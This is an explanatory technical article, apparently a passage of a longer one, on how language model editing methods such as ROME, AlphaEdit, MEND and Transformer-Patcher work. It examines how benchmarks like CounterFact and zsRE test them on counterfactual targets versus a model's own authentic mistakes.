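# Testing Model Edits on a Model's Own Mistakes

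## What a model edit is and how it is tested

Model editing changes a trained language model's answer to a particular question without retraining the whole model. A language model learns facts from its training text and stores them in millions or billions of numerical weights, where a person can't simply read them. Some of what it learns is wrong, and some goes out of date. Retraining the model on better text would deal with both problems, but it takes too much computation to be worthwhile for one fact. An editing method uses less computation to turn the model and a correction into a model that is meant to give the new answer and otherwise behave as before. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists the uses researchers have had in mind: keeping models up to date, making them unlearn sensitive information, and fixing individual factual mistakes.

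### Facts and edit requests

Most work on editing deals with facts simple enough to write as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Namibia, capital, Windhoek). To test whether a model has such a fact, a researcher turns the subject and relation into a prompt, such as "What is the capital of Namibia?", and checks whether the model answers with the object.

An edit changes the object and leaves the subject and relation the same. The survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) writes this as (s, r, o → o*), where o is the old object and o* the new one. In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) asked a version of BART, a small language model, for the capital of Namibia, and its top answer was "Namibia". They paired the question with the answer "Windhoek", which makes the edit (Namibia, capital, Namibia → Windhoek).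 Such a pair is called an edit request, and its answer is the edit target. After the edit, the model answered "Windhoek" to both the original question and a reworded one, and its answers to the other questions they tried did not change.

### How editing methods work

The obvious way to edit a model is to fine-tune it on the edit request alone, running ordinary gradient descent until it gives the target answer. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) points out that training on a single example tends to overfit, so the model can give the new answer to unrelated questions or fail to give it when someone rewords the original question. Researchers try to limit these problems by training only one layer or capping how much the weights can change.

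Another family of methods trains a second network to output a weight change. In KnowledgeEditor, the method of De Cao and colleagues, that network uses the question, the old answer, the new answer and the gradient that fine-tuning would have followed. It is trained under the constraint that the edited model's predictions on other inputs stay close to the original model's. MEND, the method in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, learns to transform a compressed form of the fine-tuning gradient, which makes the approach workable for models with more than 10 billion weights. Both methods must be trained on example edits before they can be used.

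Locate-then-edit methods start from a hypothesis about where a model stores facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) scrambled the model's representation of the subject in a prompt, then restored its internal states one at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. States just before the answer had an effect, as expected. The other states that mattered most were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject (a token is a word or piece of a word). Most of the effect there came from the feed-forward blocks, the part of each layer that processes every token separately.

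Their method, ROME, treats a weight matrix W in one such block as a lookup table. A vector k that stands for the subject goes in, and a vector Wk that carries what the model recalls about the subject comes out. To make the Namibia edit, ROME would compute k for "Namibia", search for a vector v* that makes the model answer "Windhoek", and then set

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Here Λ is proportional to the gap v* − Wk, and C is a summary, estimated from Wikipedia text, of the other vectors that pass through the block. The new matrix W′ changes the rest of the table less than any other matrix that satisfies W′k = v* exactly. ROME edits one fact at a time. MEMIT, the method of *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), inserts many facts together and spreads the change over a range of layers.

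*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds a constraint to protect what the edit should not change. It collects the input vectors of 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia into a matrix K₀ and projects the weight change Δ so that ΔK₀ = 0. Then (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀, so the block's output for those facts stays the same however large Δ is. In practice the equality is only approximate, because the method treats directions in which K₀ is very small as if K₀ were zero there.

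External-memory methods leave the model's original weights unchanged. SERAC, introduced in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022), stores the edit requests. For each new question, a small classifier estimates the probability that a stored request is relevant. If the estimate is at least 0.5, a separate small model answers using the most relevant request. Otherwise, the original model answers. GRACE, from *Aging with GRACE* (2022), stores internal states instead of text. Each entry contains the state an edit input produces at one layer, a replacement for that state, and a radius. If a later input produces a state within the radius, GRACE substitutes the replacement. *Transformer-Patcher* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a closely related method that adds one neuron to the model's last feed-forward block for each mistake.

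Finally, one can put the new fact in the prompt. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) test a version that writes out every edited fact as a sentence before the question. Since a prompt has limited room, they also test a version that searches a store of edits and includes only the four closest to the question. Whether this counts as "editing" is debatable, but it serves the same purpose as the other methods and performs well.

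### What the tests measure

Researchers score an edited model on several kinds of question, because a model that answered "Windhoek" to every question would get a perfect score on the Namibia edit itself. Four measures have become standard.

| Measure | Test question after the Namibia edit | Answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | What is the capital of Namibia? | Windhoek |
| Generalization | Which city is Namibia's capital? | Windhoek |
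| Locality | What is the capital of Botswana? | Whatever the model answered before the edit |
| Portability | In which region of Namibia does the capital lie? | Khomas |

Success rate, also called reliability or efficacy, is the share of edit requests for which the edited model gives the edit target. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines success, generalization and locality using the original model f, the edited model f′ and a request (x, y), where y is the edit target for input x. Success means that f′(x) = y. Generalization means that f′ also gives y for rewordings of x. Locality means that f′(z) = f(z) for every unrelated input z.

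Locality compares the edited model with the unedited model, not with the truth. If the unedited model gave the wrong capital for Botswana, a perfectly local edit to an unrelated fact preserves that error. Huang and colleagues instead require the edited model to stay accurate on unrelated inputs, which differs from the first definition whenever the original model was wrong.

The choice of unrelated questions also matters. Meng and colleagues found that randomly chosen facts reveal little of the damage, because a bad edit mostly affects similar subjects. Plain fine-tuning of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, carried out 100% of the edits, which would have ranked it among the best methods in the comparison on success rate alone. But the edited model got nearly 90% of the questions about similar subjects wrong.

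Portability is the newest of the four. Yao and colleagues introduced it because reworded questions often differ from the original by only a word or two, and a model can answer them correctly even if the edit has no wider effect. Their test questions use another name for the subject, reverse the relation ("Windhoek is the capital of which country?"), or require a further step of reasoning, as the Khomas question does.

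All four measures depend on what counts as giving an answer, which papers define differently. The main difference is whether they use teacher forcing, which scores each token of an answer while feeding the model the correct preceding tokens.

### Single, batch and sequential editing

Yao and colleagues note that, by default, a test applies one edit, scores the model and undoes the edit before the next request. This is called single editing, and it keeps edits from interfering with one another. In batch editing, the method receives multiple requests together and makes one combined change. In sequential editing, the requests arrive one after another and the model is never reset, so the Namibia edit must still work after later edits. AlphaEdit's standard test combines batch and sequential editing, making 2,000 edits in successive batches of 100.

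Sequential editing is the closest of these to how anyone would maintain a model in use, and it is by far the hardest for methods that change weights. In the experiments of Yao and colleagues, ROME performed well through 10 successive edits but had degraded by 100. AlphaEdit was built for this setting. After 2,000 edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, Fang and colleagues report a success rate of 98.9%, against 65.7% for MEMIT. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same figure for AlphaEdit, 99.3%, then extended the test to 10,000 edits. Performance stayed stable up to 3,000 edits and deteriorated after about 5,000.

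In those AlphaEdit figures, an edit succeeds if the model only rates the new object as more probable than the old one. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) instead let the edited model write its answer and had another model judge it. In sequential edits to an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, ROME's success rate was 1% and AlphaEdit's was 46%. SCR, a simple baseline that retrieves stored facts without changing the weights, reached 90%.

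In sequential editing, unlike single editing, a request may no longer be needed when its turn comes, because an earlier edit may have fixed the answer by accident. An earlier edit may also have broken an answer that used to be right. Huang and colleagues account for this in their definition, in which the model receives a stream of questions and the method acts only on those the current model gets wrong.

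### Two kinds of test case

The notation (s, r, o → o*) doesn't specify whether the old object o or the new object o* is true, so the same question can be used for two quite different tests.

| | Counterfactual edit | Authentic error |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What is the capital of Namibia? | What is the capital of Namibia? |
| Model's answer before the edit | Windhoek (right) | Namibia (wrong) |
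| Edit target | Nairobi (false) | Windhoek (true) |

In a counterfactual edit, the benchmark's makers choose a false target, usually to replace an answer the model gets right. An authentic error is a wrong answer the model gives before any editing, paired with the right answer as the target. Outdated answers also count as authentic errors. Both kinds of edit can be scored the same way, and a table of results may not show which kind a paper used.

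Counterfactual edits suit the question Meng and colleagues were asking, which was whether facts are stored where their tracing experiments had indicated. They describe ROME as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge, not as a practical repair method. The target of such an edit should be something the model is not already likely to output, since otherwise a slight change in its probabilities could be mistaken for a newly written fact. They therefore built CounterFact from false targets chosen for their low scores. It is now one of the two most common benchmarks, along with the question-answering set zsRE. False targets are also convenient because the same edit, such as changing Namibia's capital to Nairobi, can be tested on nearly any model that gives the correct capital, whereas the BART model's error is useless for testing edits on a model that doesn't make it.

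Tests that insert false facts become a problem when their results are used as evidence that a method can correct mistakes, which is a main stated purpose of editing. De Cao and colleagues present their method as a way to fix "bugs". Fang and colleagues open with models that produce incorrect or outdated knowledge, then report success on CounterFact, which tests whether a method can insert incorrect knowledge. Hase and colleagues observe that almost all evaluations of editing measure how well a method turns true outputs into false ones, and that this does not show how well it will fix errors. Huang and colleagues had made the same distinction a year earlier, and tested their method on real mistakes instead of randomly replaced answers.

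No term in ROME's equation refers to truth, which is some reason to expect that a method able to write any answer can also write a true one. But k and v* both come from the current model, and a model that answers "Windhoek" may well represent Namibia differently from one that answers "Namibia". The first model has a correct association for the edit to overwrite, while the second may have a competing wrong association or hardly any information about the subject. It isn't obvious which of these three cases is easiest to edit, though Hase and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which inserting falsehoods was easier than correcting mistakes.

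Whether the target is true also affects what a tester can ask after the edit. Once the BART model has been edited to give Windhoek as the capital of Namibia, the tester can ask which region the capital is in and check the answer in an atlas. If the target is Nairobi instead, that question has no clear answer, because the edit request doesn't specify whether Nairobi is now in Namibia or Namibia's capital is now in Kenya.

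## Making counterfactual test cases

Anyone making a counterfactual edit must choose a wrong answer as its target. A random string is a poor choice because it doesn't resemble a real correction. De Cao and colleagues give the example of a head of state, whose substitute should at least be a person. They also needed many substitutes, since KnowledgeEditor trains on example edits and their training set had 244,173 questions. So they took the substitutes from the model itself.

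### Targets from beam search

Beam search is a way to find a model's most probable answers without scoring every possible one. It extends partial answers one token at a time, keeping only a fixed number of the most probable ones at each step. It ends with a short ranked list of complete answers, and the top one is the model's answer. De Cao and colleagues used all the others as edit targets. For the Namibia question, a list of "Namibia", "Swakopmund" and "Windhoek" would produce two edits, one to Swakopmund (a town on the Namibian coast) and one to Windhoek.

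The procedure ignores whether answers are correct. A target can happen to be correct, as Windhoek is here, and the answer it replaces is often wrong. The BART model in these experiments answered only 22.1% of the questions correctly, so a typical edit probably replaced one wrong answer with another.

De Cao and colleagues also made most of the reworded questions by machine, translating each question into German and back. They then dropped any rewording that the model answered differently from the original question. KnowledgeEditor did better on rewordings written by people (92.1%) than on the machine-made ones (86.5%), even though the filter should make generalization easier. The researchers suspect that some of the translations changed the meaning.

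Mitchell and colleagues adapted this approach for MEND. For zsRE, they sampled targets from the top answers of a BART model with 139 million weights, even when editing a T5 model with 11 billion. Such targets are plausible, but T5 would not necessarily rate them as likely. On a measure that averages success and generalization, plain fine-tuning scored 96% on the BART model, and 58% and 87% on two T5 models. This is weak evidence that a model's own runner-up answers are easy to edit into it, because the models also differ in size and training.

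On FEVER, a set of claims the model must mark true or false, De Cao and colleagues used the opposite of the model's verdict as the target. Mitchell and colleagues picked "true" or "false" at random. About half of these random targets should match the model's existing verdict, so a method that changed nothing would have a success rate near 50%.

### One criticism and two remedies

Hase, Kozareva and colleagues objected in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) that targets from beam search make editing look easier than it is. Suppose a model gives "Namibia" a probability of 30% and "Swakopmund" 25%. Moving three percentage points from "Namibia" to "Swakopmund" is enough to change the answer, and it would be odd to call that writing a new fact into the model. They proposed testing methods on questions the model gets wrong, with the right answer as the target. In their comparison, this was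 about three percentage points harder.

Meng and colleagues cited the same criticism a year later and went the other way, with CounterFact's unlikely false targets.

A target's probability and its truth are separate matters, and each remedy addresses one of them. CounterFact targets are false and usually improbable, so they deal more directly with the worry that small shifts in probability can pass for edits. They don't test whether editing can repair a model's mistakes. Authentic errors do, because their targets are true, but those targets could start at any probability, since the right answer may be second on the model's list or far down it.

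### How CounterFact is built

Meng and colleagues started from ParaRel, an existing collection of facts with several hand-written sentence templates for each relation. They made each record as follows.

1. Take a true fact, such as (Gazi University, headquarters, Ankara), and choose one template for the edit prompt.
2. Draw a false object from the objects that ParaRel lists for the same relation, using a weighted sample. For a headquarters, this gives another place where some organisation has its headquarters.
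3. Choose two more templates for the same relation. These become the paraphrase prompts, which test generalization.
4. Query WikiData, a public database of facts, for other subjects that share the true object. Prompts about these become the neighborhood prompts, which test locality.
5. Add prompts that invite the model to write a longer passage about the subject, along with Wikipedia articles on subjects for which the false object is true. These serve as reference texts.

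The record for Gazi University has the following contents, leaving out index numbers and the reference texts.

| Part of the record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Subject | Gazi University |
| Relation | Headquarters location (P159 in WikiData) |
| True object | Ankara |
| False object, the edit target | Glasgow |
| Edit prompt | "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" |
| Paraphrase prompts | "Gazi University is headquartered in", and a second rewording that also leaves the place to be filled in |
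| Neighborhood prompts | Ten prompts of the same kind about TRT Haber, TRT Avaz, AnadoluJet, Agricultural Bank (twice), the National Intelligence Organization, MKE Ankaragücü, the Turkish Red Crescent, the Turkish Historical Society and Gençlerbirliği S.K. |
| Generation prompts | Three openings, repeated to make ten: what surrounds the headquarters, which restaurants are nearby, and how to get there |

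The neighbors are similar subjects, all headquartered in Ankara, so an imprecise edit would probably change the model's answers about them to Glasgow too.

The full set has 21,919 records, covering 20,391 subjects but only 749 different objects. That is too many to write by hand, so the records were generated automatically, and some are strange. In one, the musician Frank Jakobsen plays "pastoral", which is a kind of music in Wikidata. After the edit, GPT-2 XL wrote about pastoral landscapes and GPT-J wrote about him grazing livestock. Another record changes Tirana's twin city to Shanghai, but a city can have several twins, so the new answer need not replace the old one.

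The low starting scores come from step 2. The published procedure doesn't check a target's probability in a model. It relies on the low chance that a place drawn from the pool is one the model connects with the subject. This usually works, but before any editing, GPT-2 XL gave the false object a higher probability than the true one in 22.2% of records, and GPT-J did so in 16.3%.

### How CounterFact is scored

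The main scores don't depend on what the model would actually write. For the Gazi University record, a tester gives the edited model the edit prompt and compares two probabilities. The edit succeeds if

P(Glasgow) > P(Ankara).

The paraphrase prompts use the same comparison. The neighborhood prompts reverse it, so TRT Haber passes if Ankara is still more probable than Glasgow. Meng and colleagues then combine the three percentages, E for the edit prompts, G for the paraphrases and N for the neighbors, into a harmonic mean:

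S = 3 / (1/E + 1/G + 1/N)

A harmonic mean is low if any one of its parts is low. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100.0, 96.4 and 75.4, for a combined 89.2. A version of MEND trained on CounterFact scored 100.0 and 97.0 on the first two parts but only 5.5 on neighbors, for a combined 14.9, which is lower than the unedited model's 30.5.

Comparing two probabilities is a lenient test because it ignores every other answer. If the edited model gave Istanbul 40%, Glasgow 2% and Ankara 1%, it would answer "Istanbul" and the edit would still count as a success. Meng and colleagues also report the average gap between the two probabilities to show how decisive the edits are. On paraphrases in GPT-2 XL, ROME passed 96.4% of comparisons with an average lead of 62.7 percentage points, while the standard version of MEND passed 65.4% with an average lead of 12.2 points.

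The neighborhood score is also easy to misread. It measures how often the model prefers the true object to the false one. In their reproduction of AlphaEdit, Suresh and Hariharan instead describe it as the share of predictions that stay unchanged, in line with the usual definition of locality. An unedited model would then score 100%, but they report 89.5% for unedited Llama 3 8B. ROME's 75.4 is therefore much better than it looks, because unedited GPT-2 XL scores only 78.1.

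The generation prompts are meant to catch failures that the probabilities miss. One score measures how much the vocabulary of the model's text overlaps with the reference articles, and another falls when the text becomes repetitive. Neither reliably detects what Meng and colleagues call essence drift, where an edit to one property changes what kind of thing the subject is. After ROME changed the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. The vocabulary score can also be hard to reproduce. When Suresh and Hariharan ran AlphaEdit's released code on Llama 3 8B, they got 3.4 where the original paper reported 32.4, and they could not find out why.

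### The versions of zsRE

zsRE is older than model editing. Omer Levy and colleagues built it in 2017 to test whether a system can answer questions about relations it never saw in training. De Cao and colleagues chose it because part of it comes with human rewordings, and reshuffled it so that the training and test questions cover the same relations. Since then, different papers have paired its questions with different targets under the same name.

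| Used by | Edit target |
|---|---|
| De Cao and colleagues | Lower-ranked answers from the edited model's own beam search |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Top-ranked answers of a BART model, whichever model they edit |
| Hase and colleagues, 2021 | The right answer, for questions the model gets wrong |
| Meng and colleagues | The right answer, for every question |

This probably explains why papers disagree about what zsRE is. He, Song and Sun (2025), in *Knowledge Updating?*, call it a counterfactual dataset. Meng and colleagues state that every zsRE record contains a true fact. Their example pairs a question about when the Panzer 58, a Swiss tank, entered service with the correct year, 1958. "Counterfactual" fairly describes most beam-search targets, but not the records Meng and colleagues used. Because both kinds are called zsRE, a reader has to look at the targets to tell which kind a paper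 used.

Scores from before editing offer another clue. A better model should be more likely to give a true target already, and less likely to prefer a false one. Suresh and Hariharan report scores for three unedited models on both benchmarks:

| Unedited model | Score on CounterFact edits | Score on zsRE edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1% | 23.7% |
| GPT-J | 15.7% | 27.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8% | 37.0% |

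The scores fall on CounterFact and rise on zsRE, as expected if the zsRE targets are true. Even Llama 3 starts at only 37%, so most of these edits would replace an answer that doesn't match the true one. This version of zsRE is therefore closer to a test on authentic errors than its frequent use alongside CounterFact might suggest. However, it keeps the questions the model already answers correctly and has no check that the others are real mistakes.

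zsRE's locality questions are of the random kind that reveals little damage. The Panzer record's is about when the Wave Hill walk-off, an Australian strike, ended. When Meng and colleagues compared seven methods on zsRE, accuracy on these questions stayed between 23.2% and 24.9%, against 24.2% for the unedited model. On CounterFact's neighbors, methods ranged from 5.5% to 75.4%.

### The case for false targets

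There are real arguments for using false targets, some stronger than others, even though people want editing methods to correct errors.

A model is unlikely to have learned a false target already, whereas a correct answer with a true target may just reflect what the model learned before the edit. The figures above support this argument, which has become stronger as models have improved. Before editing, the false object was ahead in 22.1% of records for GPT-2 XL but only 7.8% for Llama 3 8B. The training data of any model trained since 2022 could include CounterFact, though Llama 3's low score gives no sign that this matters. Testers can get the same benefit with true targets by asking the questions before the edit and dropping those the model answers correctly.

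Researchers can also use one set of false edits for many models. Suresh and Hariharan ran the same benchmarks on GPT-2 XL, which dates from 2019, and on much newer models from the Llama, Qwen, Phi and Gemma families. "Gazi University is in Glasgow" was false for all of these models and will probably stay false. Real corrections become outdated faster. For example, Mitchell and colleagues illustrate MEND with an edit that changes the UK prime minister from Theresa May to Boris Johnson, which was useful in 2021 but would introduce an error now.

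However, what a record tests depends on the model, since the edit overwrites a fact only if the model knows where Gazi University is. CounterFact doesn't distinguish models that know this from models that don't. A model can give Ankara a higher probability than Glasgow and still not answer "Ankara", so even the records that look right before editing may include facts the model doesn't know. One could check by asking each model every question in advance, but that would make the benchmark less convenient.

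The third argument is convenience, since nobody has to search for errors. Early models made so many errors that this saved little work. De Cao and colleagues' BART model got almost four in five questions wrong, and Mitchell and colleagues say they had to hand-pick examples to find questions that T5-small answered correctly. Errors on simple questions are harder to find in stronger models, so the argument is stronger today. But a search mainly requires a set of questions with trustworthy answers and one run of the model, and zsRE already supplies the questions.

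Counterfactual edits also make it easier to attribute an answer to the edit. If a model puts Gazi University in Glasgow after an edit, it is hard to think of any other cause, whereas a true answer can have several. Mitchell and colleagues found that edits to T5 models did almost no harm to accuracy on other questions. They suggested that the models had not finished learning to answer questions, and that each edit might give them a little more practice. If so, a correct answer could partly reflect that practice.

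A false target adds little, though, when testing the edited question itself. The tester can record the model's answer, make one edit, and ask again. If nothing else has changed, any difference in the answer comes from the edit, whether the new answer is true or false. Unrelated edits that use the same question format would show how much of the difference comes from practice with the format.

False targets do help in tests that use longer text and related questions. After an edit that moved Liberty Island to Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that the island's surroundings include Loch Lomond. No ordinary text about Liberty Island says that, so the model must have combined the edit with information it already had about Scotland. If the edit had been true, a sensible description of the surroundings might have come straight from the training data. Such tests are useful because most earlier ones checked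 only whether the individual fact was in place and whether similar predictions for other subjects had changed, as Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) observe in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*.

None of these arguments shows that success with false targets predicts success with real mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues do address this, using the example of an edit that gives Addis Ababa as the birthplace of Ursula K. Le Guin, who was born in Berkeley, California. They argue that the edit still tests the general ability to change a person's birthplace. They add that MEND performed reliably when they tried it on real errors with the right answers, and conclude that their targets are reasonable stand-ins. But they checked this only informally, on selected examples, and gave no success rate. The check is some evidence that MEND can fix mistakes, but it is very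 little evidence about whether methods would rank the same on true targets as on false ones, which is what someone choosing a method needs to know.

### Still the default

CounterFact and zsRE remain the standard choice for new work. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) used both. Their study was a reproduction and had to keep the original's datasets, so that alone would be weak evidence, but they also used both for the five models they added. Their three additional test sets measure general ability and refusal of unsafe requests after editing, and do not supply new edits.

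In *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) call CounterFact and zsRE the two "mainstream datasets" and use them to argue that fine-tuning doesn't deserve its reputation as a weak editing method. Earlier work trained on each edit until the model had memorized it, then moved on to the next. When Yang and colleagues instead cycled through all the edits repeatedly, as in normal training, one fine-tuning method's success rate on Llama 3 8B rose from 80% or less to more than 99% on both benchmarks. They also tested the resulting method on a newer edit set, QAEdit, but only as an additional check.

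## Collecting mistakes by holding out training data

A training set is convenient for finding a model's mistakes because it already pairs questions with right answers. But a model has usually learned much of its training set, so it makes relatively few mistakes there. Huang and colleagues therefore hold out part of the training set, train a model on the rest, and search the held-out part for "authentic examples where the model makes mistakes".

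### The protocol

Their test of Transformer-Patcher goes as follows.

1. Split the original training set into an edit set, a validation set and a smaller training set.
2. Train the initial model, f₀, on the smaller training set.
3. Show the model the questions in the edit set one at a time.
4. If the current model answers correctly, leave it alone. If not, have the editing method correct the answer, and continue with the edited model.
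5. After each edit, ask the same question in other words.
6. At the end of the stream, repeat all the edited questions, then test the final model on 10,000 examples from the smaller training set and on the original test set.

For a question xₜ with the right answer yₜ, steps 3 and 4 amount to

fₜ = fₜ₋₁ if fₜ₋₁(xₜ) = yₜ, and otherwise fₜ = ME(fₜ₋₁, xₜ, yₜ),

where ME is the editing method.

The condition in step 4 makes the errors authentic. FEVER's claims are either true or false, so the edit target is always the opposite of the model's verdict. The initial model classified 88.3% of the edit set correctly, so reversing every verdict, as De Cao and colleagues did, would have given 88.3% of the edits a false target. Reversing only the wrong verdicts makes every target true, as long as FEVER's labels are right.

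The test set plays no part in the editing, so it can show what the edits do to questions outside the stream.

For step 5, Huang and colleagues reused machine-made rewordings from De Cao and colleagues, who had kept only those that their own model answered the same way as the original question. But Huang and colleagues trained new models, which may get a question wrong and already answer a rewording of it correctly. Such a rewording counts towards generalization even if the edit had no effect on it. The paper doesn't give the accuracy on rewordings before editing, so readers can't subtract these cases.

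### The five measures

Suppose the method makes T edits. The t-th edit request is (xₜ, yₜ), fₜ is the model right after that edit, and f_T is the final model. The request has Nₜ rewordings, written xₜ,ᵢ. The bracket [ ] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if not. The accuracy of model f on data D is acc(f, D).

| Measure | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | (1/T) Σₜ [fₜ(xₜ) = yₜ] | Share of edits that work right away |
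| Generalization rate | (1/T) Σₜ (1/Nₜ) Σᵢ [fₜ(xₜ,ᵢ) = yₜ] | Share of rewordings that get the new answer right away |
| Edit retention | (1/T) Σₜ [f_T(xₜ) = yₜ] | Share of edits that still work at the end |
| Training retention | acc(f_T, D_tr) / acc(f₀, D_tr) | Final accuracy on sampled training data, relative to the initial model |
| Test retention | acc(f_T, D_test) / acc(f₀, D_test) | The same ratio on the test set |

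(The paper's formula for edit retention divides by T twice, evidently a misprint, since the reported scores would then be impossible.)

Only edit retention shows whether corrections last, and it doesn't test rewordings. The final model could still answer the original question correctly but go back to its old answer when the question is reworded. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) adopts these measures and fills this gap by also computing generalization on the final model.

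Training and test retention compare the total number of right answers before and after editing, so a model that loses one right answer for every new one it gains scores 100%, although a strict test of locality would count both changes. The ratios can exceed 100% if editing improves the model. They are also relative to the initial accuracy, so a test retention of 91% on zsRE means that accuracy fell from 23.1% to about 21%.

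### How many mistakes a held-out set yields

Huang and colleagues used one model for judging claims and another for answering questions.

| | FEVER | zsRE |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Judge whether a claim is true | Give a short answer to a question |
| Model | BERT-base, 110 million weights | BART-base, 139 million weights |
| Size of edit set | 10,496 | 5,317 |
| Size of test set | 10,444 | 24,051 |
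| Initial accuracy on training data | 94.1% | 56.6% |
| Initial accuracy on edit set | 88.3% | 47.9% |
| Initial accuracy on test set | 76.9% | 23.1% |
| Initial mistakes in edit set | 1,231 | 2,766 |

Someone planning such a test has to decide how much data to hold out, and the obvious guide is the test accuracy. If held-out questions resemble test questions, the FEVER model should get 23.1% of them wrong, which is 231 mistakes per 1,000 claims. The zsRE model should get 76.9% wrong, or 769 per 1,000. (That the two accuracies add up to 100% is a coincidence.)

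The edit sets yielded far fewer mistakes, 117 per 1,000 on FEVER and 520 per 1,000 on zsRE. The held-out questions were much easier than the test questions, though harder than the training questions.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge the gap and attribute it to a difference in distribution, but they don't say where the difference comes from. Reworded questions are a likely cause on zsRE. When De Cao and colleagues prepared the data, they counted each rewording of a question as a separate example. If Huang and colleagues then split the data by example and not by fact, many "held-out" questions would have been rewordings of questions in the training set. They don't specify how they split it. FEVER has no such rewordings, so its gap must have another cause. Anyone repeating the procedure can avoid the zsRE problem by keeping all the wordings of a fact on the same side of the split.

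For the main experiment, Huang and colleagues divided each edit set into 20 folds and ran a separate stream on each, starting from the unedited model every time. Each fold contained about 62 initial mistakes on FEVER and 138 on zsRE.

### Results

For an internal state q, each neuron that Transformer-Patcher adds to the last feed-forward block changes the block's output from FFN(q) to

FFN(q) + a·v, where a = Act(q·k + b)

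and Act is the block's usual activation function. Training sets k and b so that the neuron responds to the mistake, and v so that its response produces the right answer. The method also stores internal states from 40,000 training examples and trains the neuron to stay inactive on them. On zsRE it adds a neuron for each wrong token in the answer, up to five.

The comparison included four kinds of fine-tuning, which updated either the last layer or all layers, with or without a penalty for changing the model's predictions on stored training examples. It also included MEND, KnowledgeEditor and SERA, a simplified SERAC that returns a stored answer directly whenever its classifier classifies that answer as relevant. All scores below are percentages, averaged over the folds.

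**FEVER, BERT-base**

| Method | Success | Generalization | Edit retention | Training retention | Test retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, last layer | 100 | 61 | 59 | 89.3 | 94.6 |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 100 | 74 | 83 | 96.8 | 99.4 |
| Fine-tuning, last layer, with penalty | 100 | 53 | 45 | 96.8 | 99.8 |
| Fine-tuning, all layers, with penalty | 100 | 71 | 49 | 99.8 | 101.1 |
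| MEND | 4 | 3 | 6 | 34.9 | 65.2 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 14 | 12 | 28 | 48.6 | 65.0 |
| SERA | 100 | 89 | 100 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| Transformer-Patcher | 100 | 82 | 100 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

**zsRE, BART-base**

| Method | Success | Generalization | Edit retention | Training retention | Test retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, last layer | 100 | 58 | 30 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 100 | 68 | 43 | 86.5 | 91.0 |
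| Fine-tuning, last layer, with penalty | 100 | 57 | 28 | 92.3 | 93.3 |
| Fine-tuning, all layers, with penalty | 100 | 68 | 39 | 88.9 | 92.5 |
| MEND | 41 | 37 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SERA | 100 | 90 | 98 | 90.6 | 90.1 |
| Transformer-Patcher | 99.9 | 82 | 99 | 99.7 | 99.6 |

The 100% success rates for fine-tuning mean little, because the procedure keeps training on each mistake until the answer changes. Edit retention is more informative. After about 138 mistakes on zsRE, fine-tuning all layers had preserved only 43% of its corrections. The penalty made forgetting worse on both datasets, presumably because it protects the model's answers to stored training examples but not earlier edits.

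MEND and KnowledgeEditor worked for the first few edits and then failed. Their editing networks fit only the initial model, and each edit takes the model further from it. Retraining the networks after each edit would take hours. KnowledgeEditor may have had a further disadvantage, because Huang and colleagues used the editing network that De Cao and colleagues had released, which was fitted to a different copy of the model. But MEND, which they trained themselves, did no better overall. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing for LLMs with Retrieval-Augmented Continuous Prompt Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that MEND's success rate on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 fell from 74% after one zsRE edit to 0.3% after ten. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) also finds MEND unsuited to sequential editing.

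Transformer-Patcher has the best balance of scores, though SERA generalizes better. Much of Transformer-Patcher's advantage comes from the stored training examples. When Huang and colleagues removed the part of training that keeps new neurons inactive on those examples, generalization on zsRE rose from 82% to 94%, but edit retention fell to 21% and training retention to 7%. The neurons responded to almost every input, which helped with rewordings but badly damaged the model's other behavior.

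Both models were small even by the standards of 2023. Researchers have since used edits from the same two datasets on much larger models. *UltraEdit* (2025) edits models as large as a Gemma 3 model with 27 billion weights, and *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) makes 20,000 FEVER edits to models with 6 to 8 billion weights.

Transformer-Patcher's own results don't seem to survive the change of scale. Chen and colleagues tested it on Llama 2 with preset numbers of zsRE edits:

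| Number of edits | Success | Locality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 86% |
| 10 | 57% | 37% |
| 100 | 46% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 45% | 4% |

The results aren't fully comparable, because Chen and colleagues used the version of zsRE from Mitchell and colleagues instead of collecting the model's own mistakes, and their locality score requires unchanged answers, which is stricter than preserving overall accuracy. Still, the difference in scoring alone can't explain a drop from nearly perfect locality to 4%, and a near-perfect result on BART-base is poor evidence about a model fifty times its size.

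### Each method meets different mistakes

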